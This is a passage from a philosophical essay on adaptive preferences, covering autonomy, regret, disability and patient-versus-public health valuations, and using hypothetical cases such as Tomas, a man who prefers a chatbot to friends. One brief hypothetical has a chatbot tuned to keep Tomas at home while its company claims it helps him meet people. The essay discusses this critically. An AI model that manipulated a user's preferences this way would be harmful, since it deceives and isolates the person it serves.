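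On Frankfurt's account, nothing would be wrong with her preference, since she is wholehearted. Enoch thinks that the lack of any protest makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deep the oppression goes. He considers the reply that no part of her is left to object, so her choice is as much her own as any choice ever is. He finds that picture especially depressing and would accept it only if there were no alternative.

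Christman's test, which asks whether people would have resisted a change if they had paid attention to it, has the same problem. Benson argued that the student would hardly have resisted the fashion industry's standards, because they were so deeply ingrained. Tomas could pass the test for a similar reason, since his idea of a normal week may also have changed by the time there was anything to notice.

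Endorsement can even help cause the adaptation. Enoch notes in a footnote that the fox may want to stop wanting the grapes while he still wants them, and that this second-order desire may help cause the change. Tomas may have been miserable in his first month with the chatbot and wished he could stop missing people because missing them hurt. His calm would then fulfil a meta-preference he held before he adapted. Even a perfect record of that month would show him approving of the change in advance, though perhaps only because loneliness is unpleasant.

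Stoljar's chapter on adaptive preferences in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014) gave the critics a name for the problem, *autonomy deficit*. A preference with this deficit is less than fully the person's own, even if the person sincerely endorses it. Stoljar traces the deficit to the norms people act on. One example is the "deferential wife", a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to another city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She is glad and proud to do this, but on Stoljar's theory she isn't autonomous, insofar as she acts on a false norm about what women are for.

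If Tomas gave up his friends because he came to believe that real men don't need anyone, Stoljar would presumably find a deficit in him too. But if he just likes the app, no false norm explains his choice.

### Standards that don't depend on approval

Since approval can adapt, these critics judge preferences partly by a standard other than approval. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some of the things people desire as more central than others. She uses a list of *central human capabilities*, things every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, being safe from violence and forming attachments to other people. On this view, a society that leaves someone without one of these has failed her whether or not she minds.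 Vasanti was therefore entitled to safety even while she regarded the abuse as her lot.

The political goal is for people to have the capability, and they may decline to use it. Tomas's life meets this standard if he could have friends but prefers a chatbot. But if his friends stopped calling a year ago and he no longer knows how to make new ones, he may have lost the capability as well as the wish for friends. An observer could check this without relying on how he feels about it.

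Khader gives a definition in three parts, which appears in the review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. In slightly simpler words, an adaptive preference is one that:

- is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- formed under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing;
- might, we believe, change if the person examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

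Khader drops Elster's requirements that the preference be irrational, that it form unconsciously, and that the person disparage what they can't have. The fox's preference is therefore no longer adaptive, assuming he can flourish without grapes. A woman who has carefully worked out her reasons for going hungry does have an adaptive preference if she would probably think differently in a fairer household. Mira's taste for Scrabble doesn't threaten her flourishing, so it isn't adaptive in this sense either.

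Tomas is harder to classify, because it is unclear how much human company a person needs for basic flourishing. It is also unclear what was wrong with the conditions in which he formed his preference. He had a telephone and friends within reach, so the bad condition would probably have to be the chatbot itself.

Enoch's test, which raised doubts about Mira's indifference to plays, is whether injustice helped cause the preference. The injustice must normally have been done to the person herself, and it must have shaped the preference in the appropriate way. He rejects the simpler idea of judging preferences by their content. If a woman ate too little for her husband's sake out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, that preference could be her own. If somebody used unjust means to give a person better desires, those desires would not be fully autonomous.

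"In the appropriate way" has to exclude some cases. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and coming to love playing it. The injustice is part of the history, but it seems incidental to his interest in the piano, so he can still call that interest his own. He admits he can't state the distinction exactly. The deficit also comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

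Suppose the company told Tomas that its chatbot would help him meet people, while tuning it to keep him at home. The company wronged him, and its lie helped shape his preference, so Enoch would trust the preference less. If the company was honest and treated him fairly, his autonomy is not deficient by Enoch's criterion, however lonely the result looks. A critic can't say that the company wronged Tomas by undermining his autonomy and then cite that wrong to show that his autonomy was deficient, because Enoch excludes this as circular. The critic has to identify some other injustice, such as the lie.

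Enoch accepts that people can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by learning about the injustice and still endorsing the preference. But he thinks the motives behind the endorsement probably have to be free of the same defect. An observer who wanted to know whether Tomas had made the preference his own would therefore have to check whether the chatbot had shaped those motives too.

Even a clear injustice would only be a reason to trust the preference less, and wouldn't show what Tomas would otherwise have wanted. Enoch is writing about preferences, choices and consent, and says he isn't sure what to think about adapted feelings.

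### Sensible bargains and interfering outsiders

Outsiders can easily mistake a reasonable choice for a damaged preference. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also see benefits, since the veil signifies propriety and a superior standing among Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

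Enoch agrees that many supposedly adaptive preferences are not adaptive, and asks which alternatives the person prefers the option to. A woman may prefer becoming a man's third wife to remaining unmarried in her community, and still think that she would be better off in a more equal society. She has picked the best option available to her, and Enoch says that taking it away without improving the others would add insult to injury. The case for calling her preference adaptive is stronger if she would still choose to be a third wife when the more equal society was also available. Similarly, Tomas may prefer the chatbot only to an empty flat, which is what he would be left with if an observer deleted the app. Enoch warns that finding out which description fits a real person will be very hard, and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable.

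*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar point against Khader's taxonomy, which counts forced trade-offs as one type of adaptive preference. In its example, a mother who can't feed her daughter realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a financially stable man. The paper argues that a decision to marry for this reason isn't an adaptive preference, because adaptive preferences are psychological traits. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) goes further, arguing that the critique of preference-based measures of well-being depends on a questionable concept of preference. A woman who settles for a bad option may still prefer a better one, in which case her unsatisfied preference is evidence that she is badly off.

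Ordinary people may also be less suspicious of adaptation than some critics are. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often thought she had adapted to it but tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. This matters for Enoch because much of his case rests on the intuition that preferences shaped by injustice are not the person's own. He could answer that the respondents may have absorbed the same norms as the woman. Friedman later moved partly toward the respondents' view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2003 she held that a woman who stays in an abusive marriage can be autonomous if its religious or moral norms are what she really cares about, though less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

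Outside standards also seem to license paternalism, or overruling people for their own good. Nussbaum answers that her list secures options and leaves people to choose among them. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word on one's own affairs. Injustice can spoil a woman's commitments without taking away her claim to the last word, so she may still tell outsiders to stay out of her marriage. But Pettigrew (2024) notes in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that Enoch also thinks choices with an autonomy deficit lack the usual protection against interference. Enoch's criterion therefore makes some interference easier to justify.

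Khader answers that people with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous agents, so calling a preference adaptive is no excuse for ignoring the person who has it. She treats the label as a suspicion that they would choose differently under better conditions, which should be tested by improving the conditions and discussing the matter with them. She has since objected that theories such as Stoljar's, which make good social conditions part of what autonomy is, end up treating oppressed people as suitable objects of paternalism.

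A friend who followed Khader would invite Tomas to lunch on Sundays for a couple of months instead of deleting his app, then ask what he now thought of his evenings. The friend would accept that he might go home relieved every time. This is surely better than overruling him, but two months of lunches would change Tomas too, and a warm enough group of people might win him over to a life that suited him no better. The friend also has to decide beforehand that company is the better condition. Khader limits such judgements to basic flourishing, which makes them easier to defend when someone is starving or in danger, but Tomas eats well and is safe.

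### People who have thought little about their values

The same dispute arose among people working on AI in 2019, in the comments on Armstrong's post *A theory of human values*. His scheme uses each person's own meta-preferences to settle what they finally want. One commenter thought that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and would have worried less if the scheme were only for someone like William MacAskill, a philosopher who has spent years on how to reason about morality. Other people start from different meta-preferences and would probably reach different conclusions, and if there is one true morality, they can't all be right. The commenter called for "metaphilosophical paternalism", and feared that the scheme would otherwise lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do this kind of philosophy well.

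Even MacAskill is a difficult case, because he would want to work out his values by doing philosophy, so the machine would apparently have to learn to do philosophy from him. Armstrong replied that his system would more likely produce something MacAskill could see the point of but would find partly ad hoc and poorly fitted together. Armstrong accepted that, because he was aiming for an adequate result and didn't think an optimal one existed. Another participant observed that any scheme must at some point hand control to a procedure that somebody specified in advance, and saw no obvious reason why Armstrong's approach wasn't already close to a suitable one.

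Armstrong wants the result to reflect the person, faults included. His machine would correct mistaken beliefs. If a man wants to date somebody because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the machine keeps happiness and respect as goals and steers him away from the relationship. But it has no outside standard for correcting the goals themselves. Armstrong also suggests that a trait someone disowns might have to stay if it is a key part of their identity.

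He does discard judgements that people make outside "reasonable" situations, since drugs or brain surgery could get someone to endorse almost anything. But growing up in a conservative village is an ordinary situation, and chatting to an app is now ordinary too, so the filter would probably let through both the hungry woman's approval and Tomas's.

Armstrong's remedy for terrible meta-preferences is to give more weight to the preferences below them. This would help Friedman's homemaker, because her discontent is one of those lower-level preferences. It would not help Tomas if he has come to look down on people who need friends. A machine that discounted this opinion would be left with his contentment, which also counts in favour of the chatbot.

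Armstrong allowed for outside standards. He said that if there were strong evidence for a particular moral theory, one could build it directly into the procedure that combines a person's preferences, or tell people about it and let their resulting views influence the outcome. A machine could describe Nussbaum's list to Tomas, but he would judge it by the standards he has now. Building the list in directly wouldn't depend on his approval, but Armstrong thought it very unlikely that anyone would produce the strong evidence this requires.

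## The case for trusting an adapted outlook

A boy who dreams of playing professional basketball and stops growing at five foot six will usually come to want something else. He probably never decides to give up the old ambition, and hardly anyone would tell him to distrust the new one. Even Nussbaum, who sets aside some adapted preferences, thinks such adjustments are often good, as *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) notes. If she is right, people who object to Tomas's contentment have to say what is wrong with it other than that he adapted.

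### Preferences that survive reflection

Donald Bruckner, Colburn's critic, defended adaptive preferences in 2009. He starts from the idea that ordinary preferences give people reasons to act, though other considerations can outweigh those reasons. Someone who prefers coffee has a reason to order it, but at midnight the need for sleep may matter more. Bruckner argues that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes give reasons of the same kind. People's preferences generally respond to their past choices and to what is available, so he presumes that an adaptive preference is rational until someone shows otherwise.

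Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to separate good adapted preferences from bad ones. If Mira thinks about her love of Scrabble and stands by it, she has as much reason to play as anyone else does. A belief that walking is overrated would probably fail this test, as it would Colburn's. Bruckner's approach differs from Frankfurt's because he doesn't think second-order preferences have any special role in working out how to get what one wants.

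Bruckner admits that the test needs more work. Some people would, on reflection, endorse circular preferences, and requiring full information about every alternative would be far too strict. In his later reply to Colburn, he adds that he would now say more explicitly that people must reflect on how they came to have a preference as well as on its content.

A more serious worry is that someone might set her aspirations very low to avoid frustration, endorse them on reflection, and still waste her life. Bruckner resists this objection, but even if he is right, he has shown only that it makes sense to act on such a preference now. The boy who became a contented physiotherapist has good reason to keep going to work, but he may still have lost something when he stopped growing.

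### Whether "adaptive" begs the question

Also in 2009, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticised the view that disabled people who prefer their own lives are like the fox. She mainly targeted accounts like Nussbaum's and Sen's, on which a preference is adaptive if a person's options have shrunk and her preferences have shifted towards something worse. Mira has lost some options, but to say that her preferences have shifted towards something worse, an observer must already believe that life with paraplegia is worse for her, which she denies. The observer can't then dismiss her denial as adaptive, because the label applies only if she is wrong.

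Barnes thought that the capability approach, the theory behind Nussbaum's list, was especially prone to this mistake. It seems to treat a physical disability as the lack of some basic good, such as bodily health. If a person flourishes without that good, the theorist must either take it off the list or discount what the person says, and Barnes expected the theorist to discount it. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out a possible circle here. The list is supposed to come from discussion among people with reliable preferences, but a preference seems to count as reliable only if it favours what is on the list. (The article nevertheless argues that capability theorists won't ordinarily exclude disabled people's preferences, and that Barnes is wrong to want all of them included.)

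The limits a disability places on what a person can do are also not enough reason to distrust that person's satisfaction with life, because every body limits what a person can do. Men can't give birth, and nobody treats a man's satisfaction with his life as suspect for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly rejects any definition of disability that includes harm, since that would settle whether disability is harmful before anyone had investigated it.

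In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, Barnes argues that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse. It can still make a particular person's life better or worse, depending on their other circumstances, and it may often or always cause some harm. She also argues that dismissing disabled people's positive reports as adaptive is a *testimonial injustice*, which means giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice.

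The argument about circularity seems right, and it removes one common reason for discounting Mira's contentment, but it doesn't establish that paraplegia is harmless. An observer might have other grounds for thinking it harmful, such as chronic pain, and would then have to weigh them against what Mira says. She is an authority on whether she values her life, but much less of one on whether paraplegia leaves people in general worse off.

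### Being glad of a mistake

Suppose Mira met her husband in the rehabilitation ward and they now have a daughter. She can't wish the accident had never happened without also wishing her daughter had never been born, so it would be surprising if she regretted it. But her lack of regret would then be due more to her daughter than to what living with paraplegia is like.

Harman (2009) examines a similar case in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that it would make her education harder, but also that she would love the child and be glad she had it. She concludes that she should have a baby now. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait, even though she is probably right that she would be glad.

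Harman denies that love would cloud the mother's judgment. Years later, she may see that waiting would have been better and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Because she loves the child she has, she can still reasonably prefer that things went as they did, even though her decision was a mistake. By "glad" Harman means this overall preference, which needn't be a happy feeling.

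Harman traces the girl's error to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. The same principle is more plausible for beliefs, because the standard for a belief is always truth, so a future self who is at least as well informed can serve as a kind of expert. Preferences have no such fixed standard, since what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist.

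A quicker objection is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waited and had a son in her twenties, she would be glad of him, so the same reasoning would support both having a baby now and waiting. Harman accepts this but doesn't think it goes far enough. The girl can still make the wrong choice, though people often assume they can't go wrong if they would be glad either way.

Comparing the strength of the two feelings doesn't help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. A machine that chose the option with the stronger gladness would recommend having the baby.

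Harman still thinks expected gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is better. If she stays in to work on a paper instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. But gladness may not be good evidence if it is unreasonable or results from misleading information, or if it comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Love and changed identity matter most for adaptation because they can make gladness useless as evidence about a choice even when nothing is wrong with the gladness itself.

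R. Jay Wallace drew a closer connection between love and regret in *The View from Here* (2013). He argued that affirming a person one loves commits one to affirming what was necessary for that person to exist. The young mother therefore can't regret her decision on balance, although it was and remains unjustified. On this view, regret becomes harder to sustain as people form attachments that depend on what happened. Five years after almost any disaster, a person may have friends, work or a marriage that they would not otherwise have had, and an observer would be wrong to read their lack of regret as approval of the disaster.

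### What an endorsement question asks

Harman's most controversial example concerns a deaf baby whose parents must decide about a cochlear implant, a device that gives deaf people some access to sound. Parents who decide against it may later be glad, because deafness has helped make their child the person they love. Harman considers this gladness entirely reasonable, and she agrees with Barnes that being glad to be deaf need not be misguided. But she thinks the parents should have chosen the implant, because in her view being deaf is worse than being able to hear.

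In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard argues that the parents' decision may have been right even if their reasoning was poor. She and Harman disagree about deafness, but they agree that the parents' gladness alone doesn't show that they chose well.

So anyone who asks Mira for her approval has to say what she is supposed to approve of. She could be asked about at least three things:

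- whether she is glad of her life as it is;
- whether, all things considered, she would rather the accident had never happened;
- whether the accident was a good thing to happen to her.

She can answer yes, no and no without contradicting herself. "Do you have any regrets?" combines the three questions, and the word "regret" is also ambiguous. Harman notes that some people use it for wishing they had acted differently, and others for recognising that something bad came of an act they would repeat.

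Mira's answers also support different actions. If she is glad of her life, that is a good reason for an assistant to help her with the life she has, but it is no reason for surgeons to stop repairing spines.

### Regret that patients can foresee

Doctors face a related question before treatment, when they can warn patients that they may later regret it. In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard discusses people whose lymphoma has returned and who are offered very strong chemotherapy with a transplant of their own stem cells, which can mean a month of isolation in hospital. Beforehand, these patients often say they have no choice, because they see death as the only alternative. In a small study Howard cites, a significant number said afterwards that they would not consent to the treatment again. Only then had they come to see palliative care, which aims at comfort instead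 of cure, as a real option.

Howard compares the next lymphoma patient's choice with buying a car that 80 percent of its owners regret. The car probably has some fault that the buyer already cares about, such as losing its value quickly, and the regret is only evidence of that fault. But the patient already knows that the treatment will hurt and has decided to accept the pain. She can't know how bad it will be or how it may change her priorities.

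Howard thinks regret can be warranted even if the earlier choice wasn't a mistake. She took a reasonable risk by tasting a very expensive wine, and she regrets it because, although the wine was delicious, she can no longer enjoy the cheap wine she used to like. In Frederick and Loewenstein's terms, the expensive wine seems to have raised her adaptation level.

According to Howard, hearing about other patients' regret is useful because it makes the next patient aware of how much she can't foresee, but it doesn't tell her what to choose. This seems a sensible use of the information, though a patient who has to decide within days may find it of little help.

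Howard also suggests that regret may be more reliable than approval. People are very good at adapting to their circumstances and protecting themselves from self-blame. If many of them keep saying they regret something, it probably was bad in some important way, whereas their contentment could just be a way of coping. She says psychologists have hardly studied this difference. Social pressure also complicates it, since people may find some regrets easier to admit than others. But if she is right, an observer should take a complaint from Mira or Tomas seriously and read much less into their silence.

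### The clown whose father broke his legs

In *Transforming Others*, Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. He seemed to approve of both his life and what his father had done. Almost everyone else would say the father had no right to do it.

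Howard distinguishes accepting an outcome from endorsing the decision behind it. Similarly, one could ask the shy boy separately about his friends and his mother's payments. But that wouldn't help with the clown, because he endorses both the outcome and the decision.

Howard's solution is to compare how the person would feel under each choice. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son may be glad, but perhaps only because he has fewer options and has to make the best of them. If the father leaves the legs alone, the son will be glad of that, and nobody has a similar reason to doubt him, so the comparison favours leaving them alone. For the deaf baby, Howard thinks the parents can reasonably expect genuine gladness either way, so they have to decide on other grounds.

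This test gives sensible answers, but it depends on whether we can tell when a choice reduces someone's options. Howard says the clown's father plainly reduced his son's options, whereas a deaf child can pursue the same variety of worthwhile lives as a child with an implant, though some goals will be harder to reach. Harman thinks deafness limits a person's possibilities in important ways. The disagreement about whether deafness is worse is now about what counts as having fewer options.

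### How far the defence extends to Tomas

Tomas has thought very little about his contentment, so it hasn't yet passed Bruckner's test. If he thought only about what he likes in the chatbot, he would probably approve of it. On Bruckner's revised view, he must also consider how he came to like it, including the company's efforts to keep him talking. If he learns about those efforts and isn't bothered by them, he passes, and he has as good a reason to use the chatbot as Mira has to play Scrabble.

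The condition therefore excludes Tomas if he is unreflective but may well admit him if he is reflective, even if the chatbot helped produce the shrug. Bruckner could demand more thorough reflection, but he never settled how thorough it has to be.

Harman's analysis helps more, because it doesn't require anyone to find fault with Tomas's contentment. If Tomas says he is glad he downloaded the app, his gladness may come from his attachment to the chatbot, or from no longer being able to imagine himself as a man who spends Saturdays with friends. Harman wrote about love for people, but an attachment to a chatbot could affect gladness in the same way. Tomas's gladness would then be poor evidence that downloading the app was a good idea. He could keep the app and advise his nephew not to start using it without contradicting himself.

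Howard's comparison likewise gives a reason not to have started using the chatbot two years ago. Without it, he might well have been glad of his friends, and there would have been little reason to doubt that feeling. He is now glad of the chatbot, but perhaps partly because his friends have stopped calling. This doesn't show that he should stop now, since giving up the chatbot might leave him with nobody to talk to.

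### Contentment under oppression

Barnes's argument might seem to protect outlooks that should be questioned. A defender of an abusive marriage could say that calling the wife's contentment adaptive assumes that the marriage is bad for her. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* recounts Sen's example of a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers, although the widows had higher rates of malnutrition. A government that relied on these answers would have treated the men first.

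Barnes answers that we are sometimes justified in calling a preference adaptive, but only if we have a reason to think the person's situation is bad. In the *Precis*, she says only that people aren't justified in applying the label to most of the positive things disabled people say about being disabled. The widows' malnutrition is such a reason, and a doctor can measure it without asking whether they mind. Tomas is still as hard to classify as he was under Khader's definition.

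Barnes also doesn't defend the way society treats disabled people. She defines disabled people as those in a bodily state for which the disability rights movement is promoting justice. Mira can therefore be content with her body and furious with a theatre that has no lift. Even if she isn't furious, her contentment with her body doesn't show that the theatre has treated her fairly.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* allows for such cases by distinguishing two ways a preference can mislead. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person or to what other people owe her. A widow who gives her food to her children may understand her own interests well, particularly if she cares more about her children than about herself. Her satisfaction is still no reason to give her less medical care. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, uses the same distinction to argue that policymakers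 can set a preference aside without calling the person irrational. The theatre could install the lift on those grounds, without first persuading Mira that she misses going to plays.

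## Whether people who have not adapted judge better than people who have

Before her accident, Mira would probably have said that life with paraplegia was hardly worth living. She now says that hers is good. Her earlier judgment may be more reliable because she hadn't yet learned to make the best of things, or less reliable because she hadn't lived with paraplegia. Health economists often face this disagreement because they have to put a number on how bad a condition is, and the number depends on whether they ask people who have the condition or people who don't.

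### Years of life as a measure

A common way to get the number is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten more years with paraplegia and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer changes the offer until the person can't choose between the two. If that happens at seven healthy years, the value of life with paraplegia is

$$\frac{\text{years in full health}}{\text{years with the condition}}=\frac{7}{10}=0.7$$

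On this scale, full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. Economists multiply the value of each condition by the time people spend in it, which lets them compare very different treatments.

Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, the public values life with paraplegia at 0.7 and people who have it value it at 0.9. A cure that replaced ten years of paraplegia with ten healthy years would be worth 3 healthy years by the public's figure, but only 1 by the patients'. Heart surgery that let a paraplegic patient live ten more years would be worth 7 healthy years by the public's figure and 9 by the patients'. Using the public's values therefore strengthens the case for a cure but weakens the case for life-saving surgery.

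National guidelines generally prefer the public's values, according to *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011), a Leiden University thesis on why the two groups differ.

The time trade-off measures a preference rather than a feeling. Mira could be content every day and still give up a year of life to walk again, much as the calm prisoner would still leave if someone opened the door.

### How far patients and the public disagree

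In the thesis's meta-analysis of 30 studies, patients gave higher values than other people. With the time trade-off, the average gap was 0.05, or six months in every ten years. The gap was 0.24 in the three comparisons where patients valued their own health, and 0.02 in the 22 where both groups valued a written description of a condition. Peeters warns against basing policy on such a small set of comparisons.

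According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia*, an earlier meta-analysis found almost no difference between the groups when both valued hypothetical conditions, but patients again gave higher values when they valued their own health. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* (2022) reports that there is still no consensus on whether a systematic gap exists in general.

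The severity of a condition may explain some of the confusion. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued the worst form of this bowel disease at 0.69, while the public valued it at 0.59. The two groups gave almost the same values for the two mild forms. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) found that the public gave consistently lower values than survivors did for low-risk thyroid cancer.

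The gap reverses for some conditions. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) report that people in pain value life with pain lower than other people do. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad conditions are when they have no clear outward sign. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reviews some evidence that people who have had mental health problems also value such states lower than the public does.

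These reversals make it hard to dismiss patients' ratings as general cheerfulness. People seem to rate some conditions they have experienced as better than they look from outside, and others as worse. Loneliness might well be worse than it looks, which would give an observer more reason to listen if Tomas ever complains of it.

### Mistaken forecasts

Healthy people may rate a condition badly because they don't foresee that they would get used to it. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* compared healthy people with dialysis patients, using mood reports collected throughout the day. The healthy people failed to predict how well patients adapt. They also underestimated their own moods, whereas the patients estimated theirs quite accurately. Some of the healthy people's pessimism about dialysis may therefore have come from a general tendency to underestimate mood in daily life.

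People who have recently become ill tend to make the opposite mistake and expect too much improvement. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients with spinal cord injuries rated their health on a simple scale at three interviews and predicted their later ratings. At the first interview they expected their ratings to rise by 0.16 by the third, but they rose by only 0.06, an increase that could have been due to chance. So in her first month, Mira might have been too hopeful about the years ahead while her healthy friends were too gloomy.

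If the gap arises because people fail to foresee adaptation, reminding them of adaptation should help to close the gap. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tried this in an online survey of 359 people. Participants compared programmes that saved the lives of different groups and judged the value of saving people with paraplegia relative to saving healthy people, which economists call a *person trade-off*. Some participants considered patients who already had paraplegia, and the rest considered patients who would survive but become paraplegic.

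Half of each group first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia in particular. The exercise raised the value they placed on saving people with paraplegia and brought the values for existing and new paraplegia to within 2 percent of each other. This makes sense if people had valued saving those with new paraplegia less because they were picturing the terrible first months.

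The result didn't carry over to other methods. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008) had 1,117 Americans value four conditions and gave some participants a similar exercise first. The exercise made no difference. According to an earlier conference report on the experiment (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005), participants used either the time trade-off or the *standard gamble*, in which people state the risk of death they would accept for a cure. On average they valued paraplegia at 0.73, a colostomy at 0.74, severe pain at 0.79 and the loss of a leg below the knee at 0.84.

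The researchers speculate that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect a condition to feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. If so, part of the public's reluctance would remain even if they forecast their feelings correctly. I may accept that I'd be cheerful again within two years of losing my legs and still want very much to keep them. Time trade-off answers may also reflect worry more than expected mood. *Thinking about it*, which used 1,173 American surveys, found that these answers were related to how often and how intensely people had negative thoughts about their health.

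### Attention to what is lost

Another possibility is that when healthy people imagine a disease, they picture what it would take away and forget how much of an ordinary week would stay the same. Psychologists call this a *focusing illusion*. Peeters looked for it by asking patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and healthy people who imagined having it, what had mattered to them in the past week. The healthy people named more of the things that arthritis damages. The patients named drawbacks as well as good things, and things from the rest of their lives as well as from their illness.

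It is hard to tell a bad forecast from a dislike of how one would adapt. As Peeters points out, a healthy man who says that in poor health he couldn't play football any more may be paying too much attention to football, or may not realise that he could come to enjoy watching it instead. He may also realise this and dislike the idea of becoming a spectator, in which case he isn't making a mistake.

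*It must be awful for them* suggests that the gap as a whole could also reflect a difference in perspective, with neither group over- or undervaluing the condition. A healthy person would see paraplegia as a loss, while Mira would see walking again as a gain, and people generally weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

### Whether patients use the scale differently

Patients might also give higher ratings only because they have lowered their standards for a good score. In a study Peeters describes, patients with recent spinal cord injuries rated both their own health and an imaginary condition on three occasions. The imaginary condition was the same each time. With the time trade-off, the value they gave their own health rose by more than their growing independence could explain, and the rise was partly related to how well they felt they had adjusted. The value they gave the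 imaginary condition didn't change, but it should have risen too if they had only lowered their standards.

In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) dealt with the problem by using each patient's memories to define the scale. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. On the scale, +5 stood for the best period of a patient's life before the syndrome and −5 for the worst period ever. The instructions therefore required patients to compare their lives with their own past, not just with the lives of other patients.

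The researchers invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave usable answers. Of these, 47 rated themselves 0 or above, with a median of +3, and the other 18 had a median of −4. Patients who had lived with the syndrome longer tended to be happier.

The survey may overstate how happy patients are. The unhappiest members may not have replied, and those who skipped the questions about quality of life were in more pain than those who answered. Everyone needed a helper to fill in the form, and it is probably hard to tell your carer that you are miserable. Unhappy patients may also die sooner, which would make the long-term survivors look happier even if nobody had adapted.

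Following the same people over time helps with the last of these. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. Nearly 75 percent of their 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. This still leaves out anyone who died before the second survey. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a literature review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), reports that studies have found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume.

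The French survey also asked what patients would want if their hearts stopped. Fifty-eight percent did not want resuscitation, and among those who rated themselves happy, only half wanted it. Yet just four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it. Bruno and colleagues say the answers about resuscitation complicate the patients' statements of happiness. Perhaps some patients were happy with their lives but afraid of waking up in a worse state. An observer who assumed that the happy patients would want resuscitation would have been wrong about half of them.

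### When the values themselves have changed

Patients and the public might still disagree after forecasts, attention and scales are corrected, because people who adapt often come to care about different things. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't give up the values of their old lives. But someone who still holds the old values may see giving them up as part of the damage.

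Some quality-of-life researchers regard a change in a patient's values as a distortion to correct before comparing her ratings over time. Peeters argues instead that quality of life is by definition how people perceive their own lives, so a rating shaped by adaptation is still accurate. And if some illnesses are harder to adapt to than others, that is part of how bad they are, and only patients' ratings will reflect it.

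This seems right about what patients' ratings measure, but it doesn't follow that a health service should allocate money by them. The malnourished widows in Sen's example also reported truthfully how they perceived their health. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* treats the use of patients' ratings as a moral question, and separates the elements of adaptation to ask which of them, if any, should make a rating suspect.

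Outsiders are also sometimes right about how patients feel. Peeters cites a study of national surveys in Germany and Britain, in which people who became severely disabled were as dissatisfied with life seven years later as in the first year.

People who live close to a condition may judge it more as patients do. In Peeters's research on arthritis, patients' partners gave values between those of the patients and the public. Tomas's sister might judge his evenings better than a stranger could, if she has spent a few of them with him. But partners adapt too, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they have learned something about the condition or only got used to it.

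### An adviser who knows both lives

Several philosophers have proposed a judge who has both experience and distance. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. Peter Railton's 1986 version treats the judge more like an adviser, so that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. On such *full-information accounts*, the adviser is the kind of self that a designer might choose for privileged reward.

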